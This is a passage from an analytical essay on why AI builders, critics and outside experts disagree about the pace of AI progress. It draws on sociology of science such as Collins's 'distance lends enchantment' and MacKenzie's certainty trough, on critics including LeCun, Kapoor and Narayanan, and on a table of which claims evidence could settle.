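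Researchers outside the companies also have some reason to exaggerate, even without a financial stake, because their careers depend on publishing. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) traces part of the hype to the research community, including researchers who credit AI with understanding or even sentience without good evidence. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) draws on earlier criticism of machine learning for unscientific claims about performance and for chasing record scores.

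One test of the financial explanation is whether people without such a stake also see rapid progress. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president on 16 September 2026. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they express "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and state that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Ben Green (2026) responds to the suspicion that talk of rapid progress is company hype by saying that mathematicians can see the speed for themselves.

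So money can't be the only reason that people think AI is advancing quickly. But these 42 people chose to sign a letter, and mathematics is among AI's best subjects, so their letter doesn't show that AI is advancing as quickly in other fields.

Critics also have something to lose. Mathematicians have traditionally given prizes and prestige to the first person to solve a hard problem, as Nguyen points out, and a machine that solves it first threatens this system. Someone who has doubted AI for years would also find it embarrassing to change sides. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that for much of the political left, dismissing AI has become part of a shared outlook. He relies on quotations, the first from an OpenAI employee. A poll that asked people about their politics and, separately, about particular things AI can do would test his claim better.

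Almost any statement can be put down to self-interest. A company's staff can be accused of selling their model if they praise it, and of advertising its power if they warn that it could kill people. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that has tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He writes that language models can now clearly prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, so one of the main reasons for its work no longer applies. OpenAI, which benefits when its models look capable, published its researchers' complaints about their own agents.

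### Distance from the work

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) uses the phrase "distance lends enchantment" for a pattern in such research. The people directly involved in a dispute, often only about a dozen, keep hearing one another's objections and are slow to become certain. Scientists just outside the specialism become certain first, because they learn about the work from colleagues, journals and the news, which leave out most of the doubts. People who use the results may also face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund a project, and have no use for small uncertainties.

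In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins says that scientific work looks more decisively perfect or more decisively wrong from further away. He would therefore expect outsiders to have firm opinions, whether favorable or unfavorable, and the people doing the work to have more qualified ones.

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, describes how uncertainty about a technology falls and then rises with distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, such as engineers who test guidance systems and know how the tests can mislead. It reaches its lowest point, the trough, among people who are committed to the technology but rely on other people's results, such as the managers of a missile programme. It is high again among people who distrust the whole institution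 or favour a rival technology, as supporters of crewed bombers did.

### Does AI fit the trough?

Many of AI's builders expect far more from it than the public does, but the people closest to the work also have detailed doubts about its present abilities, which fits MacKenzie's account. His engineers were judging how accurate a missile was, not how good missiles would be in four years. An engineer could distrust today's missile and still be sure that the next one would be better. OpenAI's researchers sound rather similar. They value their agents highly but complain about the agents' judgement.

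The 91% also includes staff who don't do research. A lawyer or recruiter at Anthropic uses Claude, believes in the company and hears about the research from colleagues, which puts them at the bottom of MacKenzie's trough, where uncertainty is lowest. If his curve applies, Anthropic's researchers should be less certain than the rest of its staff. Anthropic could test this by publishing the answers by department.

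The percentage of people who say yes doesn't measure how certain they are. If 91% of one group say yes but everyone in it is only 60% sure of their answer, that group is less certain than one in which 39% say yes, the rest say no, and everyone is 95% sure. To compare certainty, pollsters would have to ask both groups for probabilities.

AI builders may also know less about their product than missile engineers did. Those engineers designed each part of a guidance system for a purpose, but nobody writes a language model's abilities into it, so its developers, like everyone else, learn what it can do largely by testing it. Myanna Lahsen found a similar complication in her study of climate models. Several groups build the parts of a climate model, so it is hard to separate producers from users. The modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at spotting its flaws. The people who train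 a model at an AI company also use it every day in their own work, so they are both producers and committed users.

Collins himself shows how an outsider can be too certain. He had written about AI for years and was active in debates about it. In the 2015 interview, he said computers were "so bad at handling speech" because they were not proper members of societies. The next year, Microsoft's program matched human transcribers, although it was not a member of a society either.

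Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialisms. On this view, the Royal Society mathematicians are excellent judges of whether a model has proved a hard theorem, but their views on what AI will do to civilisation deserve less weight, as do an AI engineer's views on what mathematics is for.

### Critics who accept rapid progress

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists who test AI agents, which makes them insiders as well as critics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a superhuman agent. With Bommasani, they now say they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with many company leaders about what happens next, because they think people and organisations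 will change more slowly than the models.

Medicine is one of their examples. Clinical trials take years no matter how quickly someone finds a drug, yet some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. If discovery took four years and trials eight, instant discovery would shorten the process by only a third. Kapoor and colleagues think many sceptics stop at this point. They themselves also ask whether regulators could safely speed up the trials, so their position depends on a forecast about institutions, which could be wrong.

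In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He argues with people who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, quickly become far more capable than any human and then transform the world. He accepts that current progress is fast and that these people have often forecast it better than their critics. But he doubts that the changes will be as fast or as large as they expect, partly because extraordinary things rarely happen.

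People also read the same results differently because they had different beliefs before seeing them. Suppose one person thinks the dramatic story has a 2% chance of being true and another thinks it has a 20% chance. Both then see results that are 20 times as likely if the story is true as if it is false, so each multiplies their odds by 20.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2% | 20% |
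| After the first set of results | 29% | 83% |
| After a second, equally strong set | 89% | 99% |

Two people with different prior beliefs can reason correctly from the same first results and still disagree about whether a claim about progress is probably true. Their views move closer as more evidence arrives. In practice, people also disagree about how strong the evidence is. For example, someone who expects ordinary institutions to slow everything down will learn little from another technical result.

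Williams knows of no decisive argument against the people he doubts, so he thinks governments and others should take seriously the chance that those people are right. He also thinks that even the best sceptical arguments show only that the changes will be slower, more uneven and smaller than predicted.

Yann LeCun, who trained convolutional networks in 1989, is probably the best-known critic from within machine learning. He has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence on their own, because text contains too little information about the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on world models, programs that learn to predict how a physical situation will develop.

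In talks in 2023, LeCun also gave a mathematical argument against language models. These models write one word, or piece of a word, at a time. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each step and can't recover, an answer of *n* steps will be right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Even if *e* is 0.1%, the model has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error and about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

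The arithmetic is right, but reasoning models have shown that the assumption is wrong. They often write far more than 10,000 words before they answer, and they can notice a mistake and go back. A proof checker also catches errors that the model misses. This doesn't refute LeCun's argument about the physical world, because the 2026 results in mathematics hardly test it. Like the staff of the companies he criticises, he now has a business that depends on his being right.

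### Which disputes could facts settle?

Some practitioners and critics disagree about what AI will be able to do or what will happen when it can. Evidence could settle those disagreements, though some would take years.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| AI agents can't yet do open-ended research (Kapoor and colleagues) | Reviewers grade papers by agents and people without knowing which is which |
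| Institutions will set the pace (Kapoor and colleagues) | The delay between a new ability and its effect on, say, the number of approved drugs |
| Language models can't master the physical world on their own (LeCun) | Robots that rely on them try ordinary jobs in unfamiliar homes |
| AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically (the people Williams doubts) | Companies publish how much compute and staff time each improvement took |

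Claims without dates are harder to test. Cal Newport wrote in September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Either company could disprove this by creating it, but because the claim has no deadline, no number of years without superintelligent AI would prove it.

Part of the disagreement is over what "progress" should cover, which no experiment can settle. Bender holds that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people use it for protein prediction, chess programs, face matching and text generators alike. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how fast AI is progressing, only how fast particular systems are. Her objection was stronger when each task needed its own program. The same language model can now translate, write software and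 prove theorems, so at least those abilities can improve together.

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, including the prominent machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, object to the field's goal. They think the field measures how well machines replace people when it should measure how much machines help people work together. They could accept every benchmark score and still say the field was heading the wrong way.

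The medallists' declaration contains both value judgments and predictions. Gowers and the signatories know the same facts but differ on whether mathematics is ultimately for understanding or for solving problems, which is a question of values. The signatories also fear that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas, and Doğan questions their assumptions about what AI will remain unable to do. Mathematicians can check these predictions in ten years. They could count how many proofs from 2026 have a version that graduate students can follow, record who or what wrote each version, and ask how many students still want to read it.
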